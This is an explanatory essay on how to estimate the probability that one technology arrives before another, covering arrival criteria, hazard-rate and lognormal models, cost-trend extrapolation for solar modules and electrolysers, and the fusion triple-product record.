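# How to justify a claim that one technology will arrive before another

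## What the claim says and how to put a probability on it

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will invent, when it will work and how fast it will spread. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which fields would matter to its military, and companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. The familiar kind of forecast gives a date for one technology. A relative timeline claim is a prediction that technology A will arrive before technology B.

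One such claim is that batteries that store one kilowatt-hour per kilogram will come into use before power semiconductors (the chips that switch and convert electric power) that outperform silicon carbide and gallium nitride. A reader could draw this claim from *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), a survey by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) in which 5,352 people gave their views on 702 possible advances. Its forecast year for a usable product was 2032 for the battery and 2033 for the semiconductor.

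A person who repeats the claim may mean any of four things:

- the battery is near, say within ten years;
- the semiconductor is far off;
- the battery comes before the semiconductor, by any margin at all;
- the battery comes early enough before the semiconductor to be useful, for instance because a carmaker wants five years of sales from a design built around the battery before it has to redesign around the new chips.

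Whether A will arrive before B is a separate question from whether A is near. If A will take about a century and B about two, A probably comes first, but neither is near. If A is ten years away and B is eight, A is near but probably comes second. It is easy to mistakenly argue at length that A is near and then draw a conclusion about the order without having looked at B.

The useful margin gets the least attention of the four, but it may matter most in practice. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) judges a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than would have been made without it. By that standard, a forecast that gets the order right is often worth nothing if the two technologies arrive only three weeks apart.

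### What counts as arriving

An arrival criterion is the stated, checkable event that counts as a technology having arrived. Three stages are in common use: a laboratory demonstration, a working product on sale, and wide, affordable use. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, dated similar stages for thirteen technologies, from the car to the flat-screen television. They generally dated invention to the first laboratory-scale test. They dated market introduction to the first commercial sale or, for power generation, the first commercial unit to supply the grid. They counted wide use as starting in the year when the number in use reached 20% of its peak. They set no condition on price, so a forecaster who cares about affordability has to add one.

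The median technology in the sample took 32 years from invention to wide use. The quickest took 20 years and the car took 69. Market introduction came 5 to 37 years after invention. So the choice of which stage counts as arrival can move a date by decades, often more than the gap between A and B.

It can also reverse the order. These are the years that Gross and colleagues give for two pairs, with invention counted anywhere in the world and the other stages counted in the country named:

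| Technology | Invention | Market introduction | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video cassette recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 |
| Cash machine (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 |
| Solar panels on the grid (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 |

The video recorder led in the laboratory, fell behind on the market and was ahead again in wide use. Some of these dates rest on judgement. Barclays had cash machines in London in 1967, four years before the date in the table, but using the earlier date would only lengthen the cash machine's lead at that stage. The solar and wind pair is weaker evidence because it compares one country with another, but it does show that judging A at one stage and B at another can reverse the order. Solar reached the laboratory stage 43 years before wind reached wide use, although wind reached wide use 12 years before solar did.

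Forecasts reverse in the same way. The battery comes a year before the semiconductor if the criterion is a usable product, but a year after it (2030 against 2029) if the criterion is that the technology itself works. A one-year gap in a survey is weak evidence for either order. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) contains a larger reversal. Its experts expected deep geological disposal of high-level radioactive waste to succeed somewhere in the world by 2022, and a method for making hydrogen from water and sunlight by 2024. For wide use in Japan, they expected the hydrogen method first, by 2031, and geological disposal by 2034.

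That second criterion changed the place as well as the stage, and place can matter as much. Manufacturers sold the first large combined-cycle gas turbines, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a steam turbine, for sites in Japan and France in 1970. Gross and colleagues date the technology's UK market introduction to 1990, twenty years after it reached the same stage in those countries. The delay was partly due to European rules that restricted gas-fired generation from 1975 until 1990.

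Their definition measures arrival against the peak number in use, which suits history but not forecasting, because nobody knows the peak in advance. The US car fleet was still growing in 2014, when it reached 258 million household vehicles, and this pushed the 20% mark to 1954, almost half a century after the first Model T. Had the fleet stopped growing earlier, the car would have "arrived" earlier, even with no change in what anyone was driving in 1930. A forecast needs a fixed threshold. For the battery, it might be that a company sells a rechargeable cell in any country, at or below a stated price, and an independent laboratory measures the cell at one kilowatt-hour per kilogram or more.

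Using different stages for A and B can be reasonable. If A is a defence against B, the sensible question may well be whether A will be in wide use before anyone gets B to work even once. This comparison is demanding but legitimate, provided that the forecaster states both criteria and does not report the answer as "A before B".

### From two medians to a probability

Once the criteria are fixed, each technology has an unknown arrival date. A distribution describes that uncertainty by giving a probability to every possible date. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The hazard rate is the chance that the technology arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. A base rate is how often something happened among comparable past cases, such as the share of similar projects that succeeded. Correlation is the tendency of two quantities to move together, and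 its usual measure, ρ, runs from −1 to 1. If B is usually late when A is late, their arrival dates are positively correlated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median is 10 years for A and 20 years for B. It is tempting to stop there and announce that A comes first. But the quantity of interest is the probability of arriving first, the chance that A meets its criterion before B meets its own, and two medians do not determine it. To get it, take each future year in turn, multiply the chance that A arrives in that year by the chance that B has not arrived by then, and add up the products. (This assumes that the two dates are independent, meaning that news about one would tell a forecaster nothing about the other.)

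The sum is easiest if both hazard rates stay constant. A constant hazard rate λ gives a median of ln 2 / λ, so λA is 0.069 a year and λB is 0.035, which correspond to a chance of arrival in any one year of 6.7% and 3.4%. The result is

P(A first) = λA / (λA + λB) = 2/3.

The formula works because, at every moment before either technology arrives, A is twice as likely as B to be the next to arrive, so A arrives first two times in three. B still arrives first a third of the time, even though its median is twice as far away. The two distributions overlap a great deal. B has a one-in-four chance of arriving within 8.3 years, and A has a one-in-four chance of taking more than 20.

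The formula depends only on the ratio of the hazard rates, so medians of 100 and 200 years would give the same 2/3. This is why, as noted earlier, you can know which technology is likely to arrive first without knowing how soon either will arrive.

A constant hazard rate is a strong assumption. It means that if A's median arrival date was ten years away at the start, it is still ten years away after ten years without success. This describes a search that might succeed on any given day reasonably well, but it poorly describes a technology that approaches a threshold at a measured rate, where the hazard rate should rise as the gap closes.

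### The chance of never, and the need for a lead

So far both technologies were certain to arrive eventually. Real ones are not. Suppose that A has a 30% chance of never arriving, and that the 10-year median describes only the cases in which it does arrive. Then

P(A first) = 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.47,

and B, which is still certain to arrive, becomes the favourite. What makes this awkward is that the medians still point the other way. Counting the cases in which A never comes, the date by which A is as likely as not to have arrived moves from 10 years to about 18. That is earlier than B's 20, and yet A is more likely to lose than to win.

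A quoted median may or may not already account for the chance that the technology never arrives. If A's 10-year median already allowed for the 30% chance of failure, A's hazard rate in the cases where it does arrive would have to be higher, about 0.125 a year, and its probability of arriving first would be 0.55. A forecaster who finds "median: ten years" in a source needs to know which kind of median it is, because A's probability of arriving first is above one half on this reading and below one half on the other.

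If B can also fail, A will sometimes come first only because B never arrives. If each has an independent 30% chance of never arriving, A comes first with probability 0.54, B comes first with probability 0.37, and neither arrives with probability 0.09. The three probabilities must add up to one, and a claim about order that mentions only two of them is incomplete.

Now drop the chance of never and require a lead instead: A counts only if it arrives at least 5 years before B. At the moment A arrives first, B is still missing, and with a constant hazard rate the chance that B stays away for another 5 years is exp(−5λB), or 0.84. So

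P(A first by at least 5 years) = 2/3 × exp(−5λB) = 0.56.

The probability is 0.47 if the required lead is 10 years and one third if it is 20. The absolute dates do matter here. If the medians were 100 and 200 years, requiring a 5-year lead would only lower the probability to 0.66. With the original medians, requiring the 5-year lead and restoring the 30% chance of never lowers it from 2/3 to 0.39, though people would still quote the same two medians.

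The lead also depends on whether A speeds up B. Suppose that A helps engineers build B and doubles B's hazard rate. This cannot change which comes first, because the help begins only after A has arrived. But it shortens the lead, and the chance that A is ahead by at least 5 years falls from 0.56 to 0.47. A claim that A will come first can therefore be sound even if it is wrong to conclude from it that there will be time to make use of A. This will matter in the dispute over brain emulation (a working computer simulation of a particular brain) and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work).

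### Why shared causes make the order easier to predict than the dates

A constant hazard rate also fixes the width of each distribution, though a forecaster may have information about the width too. A common alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Arriving within half the median time is then as likely as taking more than twice the median. With a spread of σ = 0.8 and a median of 10 years, A has a 50% chance of arriving between about 6 and 17 years from now. With the same spread and a median of 20 years, the range for B is about 12 to 34 years.

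Write mA and mB for the medians and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Then

P(A first) = Φ( ln(mB/mA) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) ).

The numerator is the gap between the medians, measured as a ratio, and the denominator is the uncertainty about the same ratio for the actual arrival times. If the dates are independent (ρ = 0) and both spreads are 0.8, the fraction is 0.693/1.131 and the probability is 0.73. Constant hazard rates give a lower probability, 2/3, mainly because they imply a much wider spread, equivalent to a σ of about 1.3.

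If ρ is 0.5, the denominator shrinks to 0.8 and the probability rises to 0.81, even though each technology's forecast has the same median and spread as before. The table gives the probability for other values, still with medians of 10 and 20 years.

| Spread σ of each date | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

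In the bottom row of the right-hand column, the forecaster is 90% sure of the order despite having only a vague idea of when either technology will arrive. This is possible because most of the uncertainty comes from causes that affect both. Suppose a slump in research funding lengthens every wait by half, so that A takes 15 years instead of 10 and B takes 30 instead of 20. Both forecast dates were badly wrong, but A still comes first. The order can change only if something affects one technology more than the other, because multiplying both waits by the same factor leaves the shorter one shorter.

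A shared slowdown or speedup can change the gap between A and B without changing their order. In the slump, the gap widens from 10 years to 15. A boom that halves both waits cuts it to 5. Someone who needs a fixed number of years between the two has to account for shared acceleration, even when it wouldn't change the order.

The choice of correlation rests more on argument than measurement, because each pair of technologies arrives only once. The argument has to name the causes of the correlation, so calling both technologies "high-tech" is not enough to justify a high ρ. Gross and colleagues mention that wars and recessions can lengthen or shorten any technology's path, which makes them plausible shared causes. But their cases also include causes that affected one technology in particular. The European restriction held back gas turbines, and military demand in the Second World War sped up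 nuclear power. Two technologies that compete for the same money or engineers may even have a negative correlation, since whatever speeds one slows the other. At ρ = −0.5, the probability in the running example drops from 0.73 to 0.69.

Shared causes can also make both technologies fail, which has a different effect. Assuming constant hazard rates and a 30% chance that A never arrives, as before, suppose first that whatever stops A doesn't affect B. B then comes first in all the cases where A never arrives, so A comes first with probability 0.47 and B with 0.53. If whatever stops A always stops B as well (a permanent ban on both, for example), A's probability is still 0.47, but B's drops to 0.23, and in 30% of cases neither arrives. A is then twice as likely as B to come first, but more likely than not, A still won't come first, so people on both sides of a dispute could accurately cite these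 numbers in their favor.

When either technology might never arrive, A needs a minimum lead, and the arrival times are correlated, no formula this simple works, and simulation is easier. Each run of the simulation first draws at random whether each technology ever arrives. If both do, it draws a pair of arrival times with the chosen medians, spreads and correlation. The probability of the claim is the share of many thousands of runs in which A arrives with the required lead, including those in which A arrives and B never does. The result is only as good as the inputs, but each input is stated explicitly, so others can dispute it.

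### Where the numbers come from

The National Research Council committee sorts forecasting methods into four families: expert judgement, trend extrapolation (in which it includes analogies with past technologies), models, and scenarios and simulations. No single kind of evidence provides all the inputs for the calculation.

Measured progress rates, which describe how fast a quantity such as cost or performance improves, help estimate the medians mA and mB only when combined with an estimate of how far that quantity still is from the threshold. Hindcasts, in which a method is used to forecast known past values from still earlier data, help estimate the spreads because they show how large the errors of such extrapolations usually are.

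Base rates help estimate the chance that a technology never arrives. They can also supply a hazard rate when there is no measured quantity to extrapolate. They have to come from a set of cases that includes failures. The thirteen technologies above don't qualify, because Gross and colleagues deliberately chose ones that had succeeded. Their 32-year median describes how long success took and can't be used to estimate how often technologies succeed.

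The record of past technology predictions can correct the medians if forecasters have tended to be early or late, and widen the spreads if they have tended to be overconfident.

Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting estimates from specialists, can address any term, including those for which nobody has data. In its 2010 survey, NISTEP published the quartiles of the answers along with the median, and it let respondents choose "will not be realized" instead of a date. Both are useful, but the spread between experts measures only how far they disagree, and σ has to cover each expert's own uncertainty as well.

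The correlation is the hardest term to estimate, because separately collected medians for A and B contain no information about it. A forecaster can list what each technology depends on and see how much the two lists overlap, or can avoid estimating the correlation by asking specialists directly which technology will come first. The required lead has to come from whoever will act on the forecast, not from evidence about technology.

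## Measured rates of progress

When two technologies are already on sale, forecasters can use their price records to help estimate which will reach a given price first. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use in 1958, on the Vanguard I satellite. From 1956 to 2013, the price of a watt of solar module (the panel without installation) fell by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. The cost of nuclear electricity has risen two- or threefold over its history. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend.

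Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare how fast the costs of different technologies have fallen and test whether a forecaster could have relied on those trends to continue. They start from a generalised form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised law says that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, with a different percentage for each technology. In their data, transistors became cheaper by about 39% a year, solar modules by about 10% and electric cookers by 2%.

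Researchers don't yet know why the rates differ so much. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, note that performance improves by 3% to 65% a year, depending on the technology. They propose two causes. In some products, a change to one component forces changes to many others, which slows improvement. Technologies also differ in how strongly their performance responds to a design choice such as size. If they are right, the rate depends partly on how a technology is built, which would be a reason to expect the rate to last. Their model still needs independent tests, so the main argument for extrapolating a rate is that extrapolation has worked before.

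### A price trend with accumulating shocks

A constant percentage fall is a straight line if you plot the logarithm of the price. Real prices wander around the line. Farmer and Lafond describe the wandering as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of the price, μ is the drift (the average yearly change, negative if the price is falling) and n(t) is that year's random shock. The volatility K is the standard deviation of the shocks. For solar modules, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so in a typical year the shock is larger than the average yearly decline.

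The more familiar method is to fit a line through all the past prices and extend it into the future. It treats a shock as temporary. If a shortage makes modules 20% more expensive than expected this year, the fitted line's forecast for ten years from now barely changes. With a random walk, the whole forecast path rises by 20%, because each year's price starts from the last one. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

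A forecast can extend the latest price at the average rate of change over the last m years. This average depends only on the first and last prices in that period, because the prices between them cancel out. A period that begins in an unusually expensive year will therefore make progress look too fast.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and after τ years they have added τK² to the variance of the error. The forecaster also has the drift slightly wrong, by an amount with variance K²/m, and repeats that mistake every year. After τ years it has grown τ times as large, which adds τ²K²/m. The total is

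variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

At short horizons the first term dominates, and at long horizons the second does, unless the record is long too. For a forecast 20 years ahead, five yearly changes give 20 + 80 = 100, so four fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the true rate. With 33 yearly changes the sum is 20 + 12 = 32. For something as volatile as solar modules, that is the difference between a typical error of a factor of 4.5 and one of a factor of 2.3. (K is also an estimate. Allowing for that doubles the expected squared error if there are only five changes to estimate it from, but adds just 7% if there are 33.)

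### How the extrapolations performed

Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies, household goods and food. For each technology, they started from every year that had six years of prices behind it, forecast the price in every later year on record, and compared the forecasts with the actual prices. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Because many of the forecasts overlapped and tended to be wrong together, they also simulated thousands of artificial data sets to see how much the results could vary by chance.

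The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. The likely reason is that the shocks are autocorrelated. A good year for progress tends to follow another good year, so shocks partly reinforce each other. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's underlying shock carry over into the next year. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon.

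"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" sets θ to 0.63 because that value made the model match the overall size of the forecast errors, so that match is not independent evidence for the model. Estimating θ separately for each technology gave an average of only about 0.27. The stronger evidence is that the model matched the errors across 20 horizons with a single adjustable number, and that the errors had the predicted bell-like distribution. But the paper acknowledges that most of the records are too short to tell whether the model is correctly specified.

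Forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. This would not happen if rates of progress changed so often that old data were misleading. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to about 11 years ahead, but beyond that, real progress was slightly slower than forecast. The evidence at longer horizons comes from fewer technologies, but a forecaster looking 15 or 20 years ahead should probably expect to be a little too optimistic.

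The technologies that improved fastest were also the most volatile. A straight-line fit gives volatility as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement) and accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. Typical volatility is about 0.035 for a technology that improves at a logarithmic rate of 0.02 a year, and 0.40 for one that improves at 0.50. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

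A fast rate of improvement brings a technology's expected date closer but doesn't necessarily make that date more certain, which limits how far the rate can support a claim about order. If the noise in progress grows almost in proportion to its speed, two technologies that both look ten years from the same price will have similarly uncertain dates, even if one is improving five times as fast.

### Overtaking a cheaper rival

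Farmer and Lafond use the method to estimate when solar modules will become cheaper than a hypothetical rival. In their example, a module costs three times as much as the rival in 2013. The module's price falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year while the rival's stays flat on average, so the expected prices cross after ln 3 / 0.10 ≈ 11 years, in 2024.

A reader who sees the two lines cross on a chart in 2024 might conclude that solar is almost certain to be cheaper by 2030. To check, divide the expected lead by its uncertainty:

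P(solar cheaper after τ years) = Φ( (0.10τ − ln 3) / √(V(K² + Kᵣ²)) ).

As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kᵣ is the rival's volatility, and V is the earlier sum τ + τ²/m with the correction for autocorrelation:

V = [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

For 2030, τ is 17. With 33 yearly changes in the record and θ = 0.63, V is 47.4. Suppose first that the rival's price stays constant. The expected lead is 1.70 − 1.10 = 0.60, the uncertainty is 0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03, and the probability that solar is cheaper is 0.72. So even six years after the expected crossing, solar has more than a one-in-four chance of being the more expensive of the two. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the probability that solar is cheaper would have been 0.79.

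If the rival's price is flat on average but as volatile as solar's, the probability for 2030 drops to 0.66. These are the results for other years, up to the longest horizon in the main hindcasts:

| Year | Rival's price fixed | Rival as volatile as solar |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 2020 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2024 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2030 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2033 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The rival's volatility raises the probability that solar is ahead before 2024, because it gives the technology that is behind more chances to lead by luck, but lowers that probability after 2024. The expected crossing date is the same in both columns.

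The right-hand column assumes that shocks to the two prices are independent. If the shocks had a correlation of 0.5, say because both products depend on the same raw materials, the probability for 2030 would go back up to 0.72. The hindcasts can't show which correlation is right for a particular pair, because they tested forecasts of single technologies, not probabilities of overtaking. Farmer and Lafond therefore go further than their test when they write that they "can reliably forecast the probability" of one technology surpassing another.

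The result also depends on the length of the price record. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 41 years of module prices instead of 34 and estimates a yearly logarithmic fall of 0.121 instead of 0.10. At that rate, the crossing in the example comes after nine years, and the chance that solar is cheaper in 2030 is 0.83 instead of 0.72. Both estimates are reasonable, so a forecaster who reports either chance to two decimal places should also mention the other.

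### Module prices since 2013

Solar modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. With prices falling at a rate of 0.10 a year, the median forecast for 2019 was $0.45 in 2013 dollars. According to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, the actual price was $0.38 in 2019 dollars, which is even less in 2013 dollars. Prices therefore fell somewhat faster than the median forecast.

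For 2026 the median forecast was about $0.22, with a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.09 and $0.53. The actual price depends on where you buy. In April 2026 a common type of module cost $0.119 a watt at Chinese ports and $0.290 delivered in the United States, according to pv magazine's *Chinese module trading slows after export tax rebate cancellation* (2026). If overall prices have risen by about 40% since 2013, these equal roughly $0.085 and $0.21 in 2013 dollars. The American price was very close to the median. The Chinese price was just below the two-in-three range but well within the 95% range of $0.04 to $1.21.

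This is a good result for the method, though a range spanning a factor of 30 is likely to contain the outcome, and the test covers only one technology, a famous success. But the forecast did much better than the alternatives governments were using. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020, all from the large energy-economy models that inform climate policy. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year, which reduces costs by about 80% over ten years, compared with less than a quarter at the average projected rate.

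Way and colleagues put much of the blame on assumptions that the modellers added by hand, such as a floor below which costs could never fall. Actual costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. The comparison is a little unfair, since the modellers call their results projections rather than forecasts. But the projections in the paper's main comparison came from the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation, which should have favoured solar most.

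At a rate of 0.10 a year, a technology's price takes almost nine years to fall by a factor of 2.4, the gap between the Chinese and American prices. The arrival criterion therefore needs to specify a place, as it did for the gas turbines that reached the British market twenty years after the Japanese one. Long price series can hide differences between places. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, and from 2010 it covers modules sold in Europe.

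Policy can also move prices quickly. *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that Chinese module prices rose by over 30% in about five weeks from mid-December 2025, partly because China was about to end a tax rebate on exports. The rise undid more than two years of progress at the average rate. In the United States, *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%* (Casey, 2026) reports that import prices have risen by that much since new tariffs came in.

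These increases don't show that modules became that much more expensive to make. According to pv magazine's *European PV market faces potential 2026 price shock from China export tax* (2026), production costs had risen far less than prices, and manufacturers wanted to recover from heavy losses during the recent period of low prices. If they had been selling at a loss, the price record before 2026 made progress look faster than it was. Prices can support a claim about which technology will be cheaper to buy, but a claim about which will be cheaper to make needs production costs, and most databases mix the two.

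### When money drives progress

In the generalised Moore's law, the only thing that lowers the price is time. Wright's law is the rule that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. It comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. As an equation,

y = y₀ + ωx,

where x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is negative if the cost is falling. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.38, so each doubling cuts the price by 1 − 2^(−0.38), or 23%.

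To compare two technologies by Wright's law, a forecaster needs to know how fast people will produce each one, as well as how much cheaper it gets with each doubling of cumulative production. Isopropyl alcohol has an ω of −1.68 in the same data, which implies a fall of 69% per doubling. But its cumulative production grew so slowly that a doubling would take 30 years, while solar's took a little over two, so solar became cheaper about three times as fast per year. The record for the alcohol covers only nine years, which is too short to include a full doubling.

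If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, the two laws are equivalent, because the yearly drift is ω multiplied by r. For solar, −0.38 × 0.318 is −0.121, the same drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Production in most industries grows roughly exponentially. Its growth varies from year to year, but adding up all the past years smooths out the variation. If production grows by 10% a year, the yearly growth of the cumulative total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of production.

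This is why the choice between the laws makes little difference to accuracy. Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts for 51 technologies with both laws, and the two sets of errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law did slightly better, but its hindcasts used the actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Its small advantage is therefore weak evidence that it would do better in practice.

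Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production departs from its trend. Suppose the price of solar modules has to fall to a third of its current level. By Wright's law, this takes an 18-fold increase in cumulative production. At the historical growth rate, that would take nine years, the same as by Moore's law. If the growth rate halves, it would take 18 years by Wright's law but still nine by Moore's law. If a rival technology is due to reach the same price in 12 years, solar would then get there first by Moore's law but second by Wright's law.

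Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows, so the order in which two technologies arrive can depend on how much of each is bought. A government that subsidises the technology it expects to arrive first may cause it to arrive first, so anyone making a claim about order should state the level of spending they assume. Spending has the largest effect on a young technology, because its cumulative production is small and takes little to double.

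All of this assumes that increasing production lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Causation can run the other way, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Research, larger factories and cheaper materials can also lower costs while production is growing. To the extent that they do, buying more units will speed up arrival by less than Wright's law predicts. Way and colleagues still prefer Wright's law for planning because more effort should have more effect. They treat production as an easily measured stand-in for the effort that lowers costs. That is sensible for a subsidy that also pays for research and factories, but less so for one that only buys more of the same product.

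A forecaster also has to decide which production counts as experience for each technology. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) compares the two main types of machine that split water to make hydrogen, alkaline and PEM (named for the proton exchange membrane inside). PEM machines are currently more expensive. The paper assumes that the cost of the core of both types falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles. If production of either type lowers the cost of both, Western and Chinese PEM machines remain more expensive than Western alkaline ones throughout the projection. PEM eventually becomes cheaper if each type's cost falls only with its own production.

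PEM does better without help from the other type because the shared stock is already large, at about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline machines in the chlorine industry. Growing from 24 to 100 gigawatts is only two doublings and lowers the cost by 37%. If a technology starts from one gigawatt of its own (an invented figure) and grows to 25 gigawatts, its capacity doubles more than four times and its cost falls by 64%. So the order of the two technologies can reverse even if the measured price, the learning rate and the production plan stay the same. The price record alone isn't enough to determine how much knowledge passes between the two types, but engineers can offer evidence about it.

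### Which technologies have a price record

These studies cover only technologies that reached the market and had their prices recorded. Many are chemicals whose records come from one consulting firm's 1972 book. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote all three forecasting studies, which share much of their data, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. Way and colleagues applied the method to wind power, batteries and solar electricity, and most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The method was less accurate for hydrogen machines, which had a short and volatile record.

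Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, because their improvement was not statistically significant. This is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but they chose which to drop using each technology's full record. A forecaster partway through that record would not have known which technologies would keep improving. The hindcasts show how well extrapolation works for technologies that keep improving, and probably overstate how well it works for those that have only improved so far.

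Way and colleagues think the costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture and storage, for example, has been used commercially for 50 years to push more oil out of old fields, and its cost has not declined at all. The chance that a trend stops has to be estimated from other evidence, and it can change a forecast a great deal. In the earlier example, solar has a 0.72 chance of being cheaper in 2030. If there is a one-in-five chance that solar's price stops falling in 2013 and only fluctuates from then on, that probability drops to about 0.6.

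A technology that nobody has built has no price, so to extrapolate its progress, a forecaster has to choose some other measurable quantity and decide what value would be enough.

Even with good price records for both technologies, being cheaper on a given date is different from being first to reach a threshold. Solar might become cheaper than its rival in 2022, then become more expensive after a tariff and still be more expensive in 2030. The American price in April 2026 was already below the imaginary rival's price of $0.27 in 2013 dollars, but a 40% increase would make the rival slightly cheaper again. The probability that solar will be cheaper at some point by 2030 is higher than 0.72. On the same assumptions, it is between about 0.75 and 0.8, depending on whether one checks the price once a year or continuously.

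If the arrival criterion is a fixed price, even knowing for certain which technology will be cheaper in 2030 may not help determine which arrives first. Suppose each product arrives when it first sells for $0.20. The rival could dip below that price for a few months in 2016 and then return to $0.27, while solar reaches $0.20 in 2025 and stays there. Solar would be cheaper in 2030, but the rival would have arrived first. To calculate the probability of arriving first, a forecaster has to simulate both price paths year by year and record when each first reaches its threshold price.

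## From a rate of progress to a date of arrival

A rate of progress gives a date only when a forecaster adds two more numbers: the current value of the measured quantity, and the threshold. If the quantity doubles every D years,

years to arrival = D × log₂(threshold / current value).

In the solar example, the forecaster cared about price and could measure it directly. Fusion power plants and computers that break encryption have no price yet, so a forecaster has to choose a substitute measure, set a threshold for it, and list what else a working product needs. The formula gives an exact-looking date even if all three choices are wrong.

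### Fusion and the triple product

A fusion power plant would make electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join. The fuel has to be hot and dense, and it has to hold its heat long enough for fusion to release more energy than the machine puts in. The triple product is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects the triple products that experiments have reached since 1957.

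For a long time the triple product rose quickly. T-3, a Soviet tokamak (a ring-shaped chamber that confines the fuel with magnetic fields), reached 2.0 × 10¹⁶ keV·s/m³ in 1969. TFTR, an American tokamak, reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995. That is a 40,000-fold rise in 26 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years, faster than Moore's law for transistors.

Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had extended this trend to the value projected for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. That value is 7.4 × 10²¹, a little over three doublings above TFTR's record. The formula gives 5.5 years, so the forecaster would have predicted that a tokamak would reach it in 2000. No tokamak had beaten TFTR's record by 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu list ITER's value as a projection for 2039. SPARC, a smaller private tokamak, has a projected value of about 6 × 10²¹ for 2027. Even if SPARC is on time and works as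 planned, the predicted date will have been 27 years too early.

The next step probably needed machines so expensive that governments took decades to agree on one and build it. The hindcasts of price trends would have given little warning of this delay, because they covered products that firms make in large numbers, while the fusion record depends on a handful of experiments.

The triple product can also mislead about where an experiment stands, because a longer confinement time can make up for low density but not for low temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, passed 10²¹, more than any tokamak has reached. That puts it on the line for breakeven on a chart of triple products, the point where fusion releases as much energy as the machine delivers to the fuel. But the line assumes a temperature of about 20 keV, and MagLIF's fuel was at 2.6 keV, which is too cold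 to break even.

The triple product starts to fall close to the goal. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California compresses fuel with lasers. In December 2022, one of its shots released 1.5 times as much energy as the laser delivered, which made it the first controlled fusion experiment to pass breakeven. By April 2025, its best shot had released 4.13 times as much. These shots have lower triple products than earlier, weaker ones because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting NIF's triple product at a shot from August 2021 and plot energy gain instead.

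The triple product would have been a misleading guide to which approach would break even first. In the mid-1990s, TFTR's value was three times that of Nova, an American laser, yet a laser broke even first. The two approaches need different values to succeed, so the comparison wasn't quite fair, but someone who saw only the chart wouldn't have known that.

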